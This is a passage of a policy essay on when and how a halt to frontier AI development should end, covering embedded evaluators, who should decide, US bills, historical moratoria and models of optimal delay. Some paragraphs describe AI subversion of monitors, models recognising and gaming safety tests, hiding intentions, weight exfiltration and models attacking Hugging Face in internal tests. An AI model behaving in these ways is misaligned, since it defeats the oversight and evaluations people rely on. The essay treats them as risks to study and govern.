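4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

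An auditor could find that a company's controls were working without deciding whether its next model was safe enough to train. Outsiders can still hold companies to the accord, but it may also have given OpenAI an easier promise to keep than Altman's stronger pledge. Mowshowitz notes that when OpenAI announced its evaluators, it presented them as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

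### Giving evaluators something to verify

An evaluator with complete access still needs a definite claim to check. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" may be premature, because companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control.

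Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) applies this approach to subversion, in which a model covertly undermines the controls on itself or its successors. The pilot team will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

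Access can settle some of these claims more fully than others. If a model has tried to disable a monitor during internal use, a search of the records may find the attempt, and one clear case would refute a claim that this never happened. Evaluators can test detection by planting examples of subversion and counting how many the monitors miss, though real subversion may look different. Failing to provoke subversion in tests is weaker evidence, because the model may have recognised the tests.

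Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight when deciding what to develop. A restart rule could give the findings more weight by listing the required claims in advance and keeping the halt in place until evaluators have verified all of them.

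## Who should decide that a halt may end?

After evaluators report their findings, somebody has to decide whether the evidence is enough to end the halt. For AI, people have proposed the developer, an auditor paid by the developer, a specialist agency, ministers, the legislature, the courts, an international body and the public. Ideally, the decider would understand the evidence, gain nothing from either outcome, have the power to enforce the decision and be accountable to the people at risk, but no candidate meets all four criteria.

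Several authorities can share the decision. To restart, a Japanese reactor needs its regulator's approval and, by custom, a governor's consent. An aircraft that one country has cleared may still need clearance from another. Sharing works badly when nobody has settled who makes the final decision, as the American government found after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

### The deepwater drilling moratorium of 2010

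On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers, and oil leaked from the well for 87 days. On 27 May, President Barack Obama announced a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling, and his Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered it the next day. The order barred new wells in more than 500 feet (about 150 metres) of water and required crews already drilling 33 such wells to stop as soon as they safely could. It set no standard that a company could meet to resume before the six months ended.

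Salazar could hardly leave the judgement to the specialist agency, the Minerals Management Service, which he was already breaking up. It had approved BP's plans, and it both inspected the rigs and collected the government's income from offshore oil.

Salazar relied instead on a safety report that his department had written in 30 days. According to its summary, seven experts identified by the National Academy of Engineering had peer-reviewed the recommendations. Five of them, and three other engineers the department had consulted, publicly objected that they had never endorsed the moratorium. They had expected a more limited halt, and the general one went into the report after their final review. They thought it would do economic damage without making drilling measurably safer. They wrote that Salazar was free to recommend what he liked, but not "to use our names to justify his political decisions".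 The department apologised. In November its inspector general found that late edits by White House staff had made it look as though the engineers had reviewed the moratorium itself.

The same thing could happen when a halt ends. An evaluator who confirms that an AI company's monitors work hasn't agreed that the company should resume training, but a minister who wants it to resume could easily give the impression that the evaluator has.

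Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply ships to the rigs, and other companies sued the government. On 22 June a federal judge in New Orleans, Martin Feldman, blocked the moratorium. He thought the companies would probably show it was arbitrary, because the safety report did not explain how one rig's failure made all the others dangerous. He asked whether one dangerous aircraft makes all aircraft dangerous. Aircraft of a grounded type share one design, but these rigs had various designs and owners. The better argument for a general halt was that BP's struggle to close the well suggested that no company could quickly stop a blowout at that depth, whichever rig it used.

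An appeals court refused to restore the moratorium while the case continued. On 12 July Salazar replaced it with a second suspension and set out much more evidence for it. This one applied to rigs with certain kinds of blowout preventer, the stack of valves that should seal a well in an emergency, and it covered most of the same rigs. It would end by 30 November, or earlier if Salazar was satisfied that drilling was safer, that companies could contain a deepwater blowout, and that there was enough equipment to deal with another spill while BP's was using so much of it. Michael Bromwich, who ran the agency that had replaced the Minerals Management Service, held eight public meetings on these points and reported to Salazar on 1 October.

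Salazar lifted the suspension on 12 October, seven weeks early. BP had permanently sealed its well in September, which freed equipment for other spills. Companies that wanted to drill had to follow new rules on well design, cementing and blowout preventers, and independent engineers did some of the checks. Each company's chief executive had to certify compliance, and the company had to show that it could contain a blowout.

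Even then, every well needed a permit. On 28 February 2011, after companies had assembled the containment equipment, the government issued the first permit for a well of the kind the moratorium had stopped. The industry complained that the moratorium had in effect continued. Feldman partly agreed, and in February he held the government in contempt for issuing the second suspension, but an appeals court overturned that finding in 2012.

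The court made Salazar give better reasons, and the second order was much more useful to the companies because it showed what they had to do. But neither a judge nor a minister could tell whether the containment equipment would work, and the certificates did not settle that question. A chief executive's signature gives the government somebody to hold responsible if the company has broken the rules, but the chief executive also wants to drill.

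### Should AI companies decide for themselves?

In January, Anthropic will judge for itself whether it has made enough progress on safety to start pretraining. The usual objection is that the same competition that discourages a company from pausing also gives it a reason, once it has paused, to conclude that the danger is over.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes this argument about Amodei. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. In Karpf's view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and the company can revise them whenever they get in its way.

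Karpf does not think embedded evaluators would solve the problem without the legal backing that bank supervisors have, and he asks who would pay them. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn as much, the money will probably come from people who have invested in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth of that for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff, they will eventually apply to join the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

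Since Karpf wrote in September, Amodei has asked for a law that would let the government block a model, which answers much of the charge that he wants the industry to regulate itself. His proposal doesn't address the point about pay, which applies to any evaluator who might want a job at the company later, even one who takes no money from it now.

The companies answer that they hold the relevant knowledge. Amodei argues that the risk depends on what safeguards the developers choose, how carefully they train a model and how well they can see what it is doing, and so is not a fixed number that an outsider could look up. He also maintains that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, or part of its lead, for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

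The companies are right that they know their systems best, which is a good reason to have them write the safety case. But they also have an interest in the result that they can't give up. Since they can share their knowledge by showing an evaluator their transcripts and training records, somebody else can decide whether the case is good enough, as the NRC does with reactors.

### Permission to proceed or proof of danger?

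The law can put the burden of proof on the company or on the regulator. An American drug company must show regulators that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. But companies can sell dietary supplements without approval, and regulators must show that a supplement is unsafe before removing it. The Food and Drug Administration did not ban supplements containing ephedra, a stimulant, until 2004, after years of reports of strokes and heart attacks. If AI models needed a licence, as medicines do, a halted model would stay halted until its developer justified ending the halt, whereas if the law treated models like supplements, a halt would last only as long as the government could justify it.

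A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closest to a licence. According to Biometric Update, it would require developers above a compute threshold to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme, and they could deploy a model only if they complied. That is a weaker condition than passing the programme's tests.

The main AI safety bill before Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), puts the burden on the government. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) announced it on 23 July with sponsors from both parties, and it is pending in committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion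 in damage, from a single incident.

Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order on 1 March. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, though the Secretary may have chosen the officer in charge. The provisional order lapses by 15 April. A final order can replace it for up to 90 days, until mid-July, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. A federal court can overturn a final order if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

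The bill also has a proper restart rule, which Anthropic lacked in June when the government suspended its models. Every order must state the criteria for lifting it. The Secretary must lift the order if the developer meets those criteria, or if the risk would no longer be imminent without the order. If the developer applies to have the order lifted, the Secretary must answer within 14 days and give written reasons. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) adds that no federal official could restrict a model on these grounds in any other way.

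But a halted model could also return because the Secretary did nothing and the order lapsed. Emergency orders require a finding of imminent danger, so it is unclear whether the Secretary could use one to hold back a model only because nobody knew whether it was safe.

Anthropic's draft bill would make it harder to stop a model. Politico published the draft on 16 October, after the company circulated it in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and no other agency could suspend one. The thresholds for deaths and damage are the same as in the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators.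 The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

| Design | Who can hold a model back | Burden of proof | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | An agency, by refusing approval | The developer must show that the model meets the standard | The model stays stopped |
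| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary, before any hearing | The Secretary must show imminent danger, and make a new finding for each renewal | The order should end |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | The department must convince the court of imminent danger | The model stays available |

The two bills also differ over who supplies the evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators need a federal licence and must show they are independent of the AI industry. They can lose the licence if models they have approved turn out to be too dangerous. Anthropic's draft lets evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the developer, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI predicted that these evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Hashim does credit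 the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and automated AI research.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard it against abuse. He accepted that the bar can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that the government should be able to take a model down first and debate the decision later, because some AI disasters could not be undone. Mowshowitz also takes the danger of abuse seriously and wants a formal procedure that developers could quickly challenge in court.

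Anthropic had good reason to fear an official who could stop its models without stating any conditions. But the FRONTIER Act would address much of that fear through written criteria, a hearing and an early expiry date, and the government would not have to win a court case while the danger continued. Anthropic's draft might not have prevented another suspension like the one in June, since Cimino said the draft would leave export controls in place.

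Both bills would also stop states from making many of their own rules for frontier developers. Anthropic promised to rewrite that part of its draft, and by November Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements and leave states free to go further in most areas. A stricter state could then keep a model off its market after the federal government had cleared it.

### Strengths and weaknesses of each decider

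Other proposals give the power to different officials. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. An older model law, reviewed in Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, would create a specialist agency for frontier AI with its own emergency powers.

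| Decider | Case for | Case against | Who proposes it for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model best and can act at once | Gains from resuming | AI companies, in their safety frameworks |
| Paid auditor | Has expertise and can apply one standard to several companies | May lose clients by being strict | Alaga and Schuett, until the law requires pauses |
| Specialist agency | Builds up expertise and can demand evidence | Takes time to set up and may grow too close to the industry | The older model law; Sanders and Casar |
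| Ministers | Can act fast, see secret intelligence and answer to voters | May use the power for political ends | The FRONTIER Act; the AI Kill Switch Act |
| Legislature | Has the strongest democratic authority | Is slow, and may keep a halt going by failing to agree | Sanders, in the data centre bill |
| Courts | Make officials give reasons and can protect developers from abuse | Depend on the evidence the parties bring, and have little technical expertise | Anthropic's draft, for blocking a model |
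| International body | Can hold rival countries to one standard | Any country with a veto can prevent a decision | PauseAI; Scher and colleagues |
| Public | Bears the risk and can judge whether the benefits are worth it | Can't measure the risk, and it is unclear whose votes should count | Future of Life Institute, as one of two conditions |

A specialist agency is best suited to judge the evidence, because it can hire people who understand it and retain them from one case to the next. One such agency, the Minerals Management Service, would have been a better judge if it had not also depended on drilling for revenue. Ministers are better suited to emergencies, when acting a few days sooner may matter more than a careful review. If a minister stops a model, an agency could write the restart condition and decide when the developer has met it, so that the minister could not quietly change the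 terms. Courts could then check whether the minister and the agency had followed the rules.

### When several countries have to agree

A national agency can't end an international halt. The moratorium on commercial whaling shows how much the voting rule can matter. The International Whaling Commission voted for it in 1982 and agreed to review the evidence and consider new catch limits by 1990. Its scientists developed a cautious method for setting those limits, and the commission accepted the method in 1994. But lifting the moratorium takes three-quarters of the votes, and the members never agreed on the inspection rules meant to accompany the method. Many governments had also come to oppose whaling altogether, so better evidence about whale numbers would not have changed their votes.

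Some countries resumed whaling alone. Norway had formally objected to the moratorium, so it was not bound by it, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed the next day. The moratorium survived because whaling by a few countries did not force the others to start. An AI halt would be much more fragile, since a country that resumed could gain a military or economic lead, and a serious accident there could harm people everywhere.

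The veto that Plan S gives the United States and China would prevent some good restarts as well as bad ones. If each government independently approved 80 per cent of sound safety cases and 20 per cent of faulty ones, 64 per cent of sound cases and 4 per cent of faulty ones would win approval from both. If ten governments had vetoes, only about 11 per cent of sound cases would be approved. In practice the governments would rely on much of the same data, so a second veto would catch fewer mistakes than in this example.

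If every country must agree to end an open-ended halt, the most cautious government can prolong it. A veto has the opposite effect if the halt expires unless every country renews it, because the most impatient government can then end the halt by refusing.

As a compromise, a technical body could approve small increases in compute by majority vote, while ending the halt altogether would require both main powers to agree. Small steps would not depend on good relations between Washington and Beijing. Seats on the technical body would give countries without frontier developers more say than they have in Plan S. These countries would share the danger but have less to gain from hurrying.

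### Public consent

Whether people should accept a given risk from resuming AI development depends on what they expect to gain, who would get the benefits and whether those who refused could avoid the risk. People might also object to a perfectly safe system because it would take their jobs or give one company too much power. Amodei writes that society "must have a say" in how people use AI and counts time for public debate among the benefits of slowing down.

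Consent to the risk should be a separate condition from safety, with its own evidence. For example, the biologists at Asilomar had the expertise to judge containment, but nobody had asked them to accept the risk on behalf of their neighbours.

Existing polls show that Americans want caution, but not what would persuade them to end a halt. The 64 per cent in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll combined people who opposed superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable with people who never wanted it. If such proof arrived, the two groups would disagree about whether to resume. Gallup asked a fairer question the same year, because both options mentioned a drawback. Eighty per cent of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down, and 9 per cent preferred the fastest development even if that meant fewer rules. But people who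 want rules may still disagree about whether a company that has followed them should be allowed to resume.

A useful poll would describe a specific plan, the estimated risk, how sure the experts were and who would benefit. It would also ask about continuing the halt and describe that option in the same detail, including the treatments and income that people might have to wait for. Few people have thought about this choice in detail, so small changes in wording could change the result. A citizens' panel would have time to question experts, as residents of Cambridge did about recombinant DNA in 1976, but a few dozen people can't consent for a whole country. A government could ask a panel to examine the plan and publish its reasons before a wider vote.

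## How strict should the conditions be, given the costs of resuming too early or too late?

A restart condition that is too loose lets work resume while the danger is still high, as happened with the first shuttle flight after the loss of Columbia, but one that is too strict delays the benefits unnecessarily. The right level depends on how fast waiting reduces the danger, how bad a catastrophe would be and how much people lose with each year of delay.

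### When is another year worth waiting?

Suppose *p*(*t*) is the chance that resuming after *t* years causes a catastrophe, *L* is the loss if it does, and *c* is the cost of each year of delay. Resuming after *t* years then has an expected cost of *p*(*t*)*L* + *ct*. Another year of waiting adds *c* to this total but subtracts that year's fall in *p*, multiplied by *L*. People should therefore keep waiting as long as

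(yearly fall in *p*) × *L* > *c*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *L* is 1,000 units and *c* is 10 units a year. The chance of catastrophe starts at 10 per cent, and safety research cuts it by two-fifths each year.

| Years waited | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 6% | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| 2 | 3.6% | 36 | 20 | 56 |
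| 3 | 2.2% | 22 | 30 | 52 |
| 4 | 1.3% | 13 | 40 | 53 |
| 5 | 0.8% | 8 | 50 | 58 |

The best time to resume is after three years. This is equivalent to requiring that the risk fall to 2.5 per cent, because below that level another year of research would reduce it by less than one percentage point.

Suppose research stalls after the first year, with the chance at 6 per cent. If the stall is permanent, waiting gains nothing, so people should either resume at once or never. Resuming has an expected loss of 60 units, which is worth accepting only if the technology would bring more than six years' worth of benefits. If the stall lasts one year, it is worth waiting through, because two further years of progress would then reduce the expected loss by 38 units, while three years of delay would lose 30 units of benefits. If it lasts two years, the delay would lose 40 units, slightly more than the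 38 gained.

The answer also changes if the loss is permanent. People can rebuild after most disasters and learn from them, but human extinction would also eliminate everything humanity might have gained later. If *L* is ten times larger, the limit falls to 0.25 per cent and the best wait rises from three years to eight. If *L* includes the loss of all future generations, even a tiny reduction in risk could justify a very long delay.

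The cost of delay may also change over time. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that stopping AI will become more expensive as AI accounts for more of economic growth. That would favour waiting early, when less growth would be lost.

### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) applies a similar rule to the launch of superintelligence and finds that long waits are rarely best. He counts only the effects on people already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97 per cent.

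When people can choose the date, the main cost of waiting is that some of them die first. Bostrom's formula is

best delay = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p*₀ is the risk at the start, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the result is negative, the best delay is zero. A starting risk of 20 per cent gives these results:

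| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 10% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1% |

A long wait is unnecessary when research is very fast and pointless when it is very slow. The formula therefore sets a looser safety standard when researchers are making less progress, a counterintuitive result that comes from counting the people who die while they wait.

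The formula probably exaggerates those deaths. Its death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent a year, gives the right average lifespan but spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive will die later, when they are old. Bostrom's figure of about 170,000 deaths a day is roughly 0.8 per cent of the population a year. If risk falls by 20 per cent a year, using 0.8 per cent raises the best delay from about three years to about eight. The true figure would be somewhat below eight because the death rate rises as people age.

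Bostrom's more detailed models assume that safety research speeds up once the finished system exists, because researchers can study it directly and use it in their work. Under that assumption, the best plan in many cases is to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This works only if the system is safe to keep and study during the pause. The models that attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal tests did not meet that condition.

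In another of his models, systems take safety tests, and a system's chance of failing each test equals its actual risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 20 per cent risk therefore passes four times in five. Even these crude tests help, because people can launch early after a series of passes and wait longer after failures. This is a good argument for basing a restart on evidence instead of a date, but it assumes that a dangerous system won't recognise the tests and behave well to pass them.

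In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's argument accelerationism, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances. How strict the conditions should be depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom had also planned to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk, but left that for future work. When a reader objected that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, Bostrom agreed, but noted that they may want happy lives for their parents too, which favours an earlier launch. He treats concern for existing people as one part of a more complete ethical view.

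Even among existing people, the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable, so the two groups could disagree about a restart even if they agreed about the risk.

### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) weighs income as well as lifespan. He imagines that AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent yearly chance of human extinction. How long people should use it depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as they get richer. If each doubling of income is equally valuable, they should use AI for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If well-being instead approaches a ceiling as income rises, a more cautious assumption common in economics, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of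 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, they should not use AI at all in either case.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than higher incomes do. In a second model, AI brings a one-time risk of extinction at the start. Under the cautious assumption, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent in exchange for 10 per cent growth. Even infinite income would raise this limit to only 7.1 per cent, but if AI also halved the death rate, the limit would be 29 per cent. An authority that doubts AI will soon extend lives should therefore set a much stricter condition.

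Jones notes that his models leave out the possibility of delaying AI while safety research reduces the risk. He also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, though many people would consider extinction much worse. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's work to pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the paper's table of best pauses, and said that a corrected version favoured a pause in some cases.

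The earlier paper *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept even more. The second finding is another reason not to let a small group of developers choose the limit, even if they would die in the catastrophe too.

### Can a temporary halt become a permanent ban?

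After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government shut the country's seven oldest reactors for a three-month review. None of them restarted, and that summer parliament voted to close the rest in stages. Since 2023, opponents of an AI pause have used this case to argue that a temporary halt could become indefinite. If developers had to prove that their systems were safe and nobody knew how, governments would probably keep extending the halt.

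Bostrom describes how a launch could be postponed indefinitely without anyone intending it. The people in charge might always prefer to launch a little later, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. They might also always be fairly young and healthy, so each new group would have the same reason to wait as the last.

When a leading company pauses alone, its pause ends once a rival catches up. A tightly enforced global ban is the most effective kind of halt, but no rival could catch up under it, so Bostrom thinks it is more likely to become permanent.

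In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht, who writes about international AI policy, expects a pause to do damage even if it ends. He argues that AI is now developing under unusually good conditions, because several private companies share the lead, democracies control most of the supply chain, and developers need so many chips that governments can keep track of them. He says a pause "resets the race", and these conditions might not return. He also expects American politicians to pass a popular domestic moratorium and leave the difficult treaty for later, which would give chips, money and researchers time to move abroad.

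*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that it makes no sense to treat the restart as a random new draw, because people would use a pause to improve the situation. Leicht answered in the comments that today's AI industry depends on continued investment and probably wouldn't survive a pause intact. Some chips would go to other uses, and developers might look for ways to build advanced AI with fewer chips, out of sight of the authorities. No field-wide pause has tested this prediction. It is less plausible if companies can keep selling access to existing models during the pause, since they would still have income.

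Leicht is more sympathetic to pacing in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (November 2026), but complains that nobody has worked out how to do it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who signed the July statement on pacing, has a mild version in mind, a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*).

### Why a loose condition may achieve little

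A short halt with a loose condition is unlikely to become permanent, but may not reduce the danger. *We're Not Ready*, a 2023 essay, warned that adequate protection would require major advances in alignment and information security, and even decades might not be enough. If so, a six-month halt would end with most of the work still to do.

A pause could make matters worse by giving less careful companies time to catch up with the leaders. PauseAI accepts this risk but argues that it is a problem for pauses with a fixed length, because every company can resume on the same day. If companies must show that they can build AI safely before they resume, those that catch up still have to meet that condition.

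Leicht proposes instead to require transparency, build a market for independent audits, and then write narrow rules for the problems the auditors find. *Contra Leicht* asks what would happen if the auditors found a danger that only a global pause could reduce. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, similarly argues that if humanity's survival required a slowdown, rejecting restraint altogether would amount to saying "our plan is to die". Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, thinks people should at least develop the ability to slow down.

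A strict condition need not lead to a permanent ban. A commenter on *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* expected people to want to resume once they had good reason to trust AI systems. Companies would press for a restart because they could earn so much from stronger models. Germany faced less pressure to restart nuclear power because it could get electricity from other sources and the industry had been unpopular for decades. The conditions most likely to become bans are those that nobody knows how to meet, such as a proof of complete safety. A risk limit of 0.25 per cent is very strict, but researchers with a credible way to estimate the risk could tell when they were getting closer to it.

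### Would development jump when the halt ended?

People in the field call the chips and ideas that accumulate during a pause an "overhang". 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* includes an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. If that continued through a two-year pause, capacity would grow about 11-fold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. If both trends continued, developers could do as much by the end of the pause as if they had nearly 100 times the original chips.

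*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argued in 2023 that such a sudden jump could concentrate enormous power in one or a few AI systems. Bostrom adds that society would have had no chance to get used to the systems in between.

Nobody has measured this effect, because no such pause has happened. A hundredfold increase is probably too high, since companies would have less reason to buy chips they could not use for training. If Leicht is right that a pause would drive away investors, far fewer chips would accumulate. *Contra Leicht* argues that the overhang hardly matters, because progress will speed up much more once AI systems do research without people. This isn't very reassuring, since more chips would also let companies run more of those AI researchers.

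Carlsmith points out that any chips outside governments' control would become more dangerous each year as methods improved. This could limit how long a halt lasts, and therefore how strict the conditions for resuming can usefully be. If a halt is likely to collapse after five years, setting a condition that takes ten years to meet will probably lead to an uncontrolled restart.

A staged restart would spread out the jump. If developers' methods had become nine times more efficient, restoring the old compute cap would immediately allow much stronger models. A regulator could instead start the cap at a ninth of its old level and triple it every six months. That would spread the hundredfold increase over about two and a half years, not counting further progress, and give evaluators six months to test the models built at each stage.

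### Safeguards against both mistakes

| Safeguard | If work might resume too early | If work might resume too late | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Judges can keep the halt if the evidence is poor | Judges have to reconsider the halt | They may put off the decision |
| Expiry date | No protection | The halt ends unless somebody renews it | Work may resume while it is still dangerous |
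| Automatic re-halt | Work stops again at the first warning | Judges can approve a restart with less fear | The first failure may be irreversible |
| Permitted safety research | Researchers may find dangers before the restart | Faster progress shortens the wait | The research may create dangerous models |
| Conditions fixed before the halt | Judges can't loosen them to suit the results | Judges can't keep tightening them | Later findings may show that they were wrong |

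A review date alone is not enough, as the whaling moratorium shows. A better clause would require the judges either to end the halt or to publish what evidence is still missing and how developers could supply it. An expiry date would end the halt more reliably, but it suits only cases where resuming by mistake would do limited harm. A catastrophe could cause permanent loss, so a general AI halt should continue by default, with frequent reviews to keep it from being forgotten.

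If faults show up while they are still small, automatic re-halting lowers *L* in the waiting rule and so justifies an earlier restart. *AI pause* argues that one successful pause would make another more likely, partly because people would know it was possible. But it also warns that the danger keeps growing during the time it takes to stop. A re-halt rule should therefore name the trigger in advance, such as a model copying its own weights out of the company, and let a regulator stop work before investigating. Such a rule offers little protection against a system that hides its intentions until nobody can stop it. Jones reports that Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have shown that it can be best to adopt a transformative technology later if its harms are partly irreversible.

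Permitting safety research makes *p* fall faster, but somebody has to approve the experiments. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. Green-lighting is harder for rival countries to do together, because their evaluators may need to see each other's methods. He warns against putting off work on green-lighting, because it could become urgent very quickly if a halt starts to fail.

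Governments should write the restart conditions before the halt begins, when nobody yet knows which developer the conditions will favour. Governments will learn things during the halt that justify changes, so they could allow changes that are published with reasons and apply only to tests developers have not yet run. Judges could then correct a bad condition, but the correction would not apply to a test that a model had already failed.
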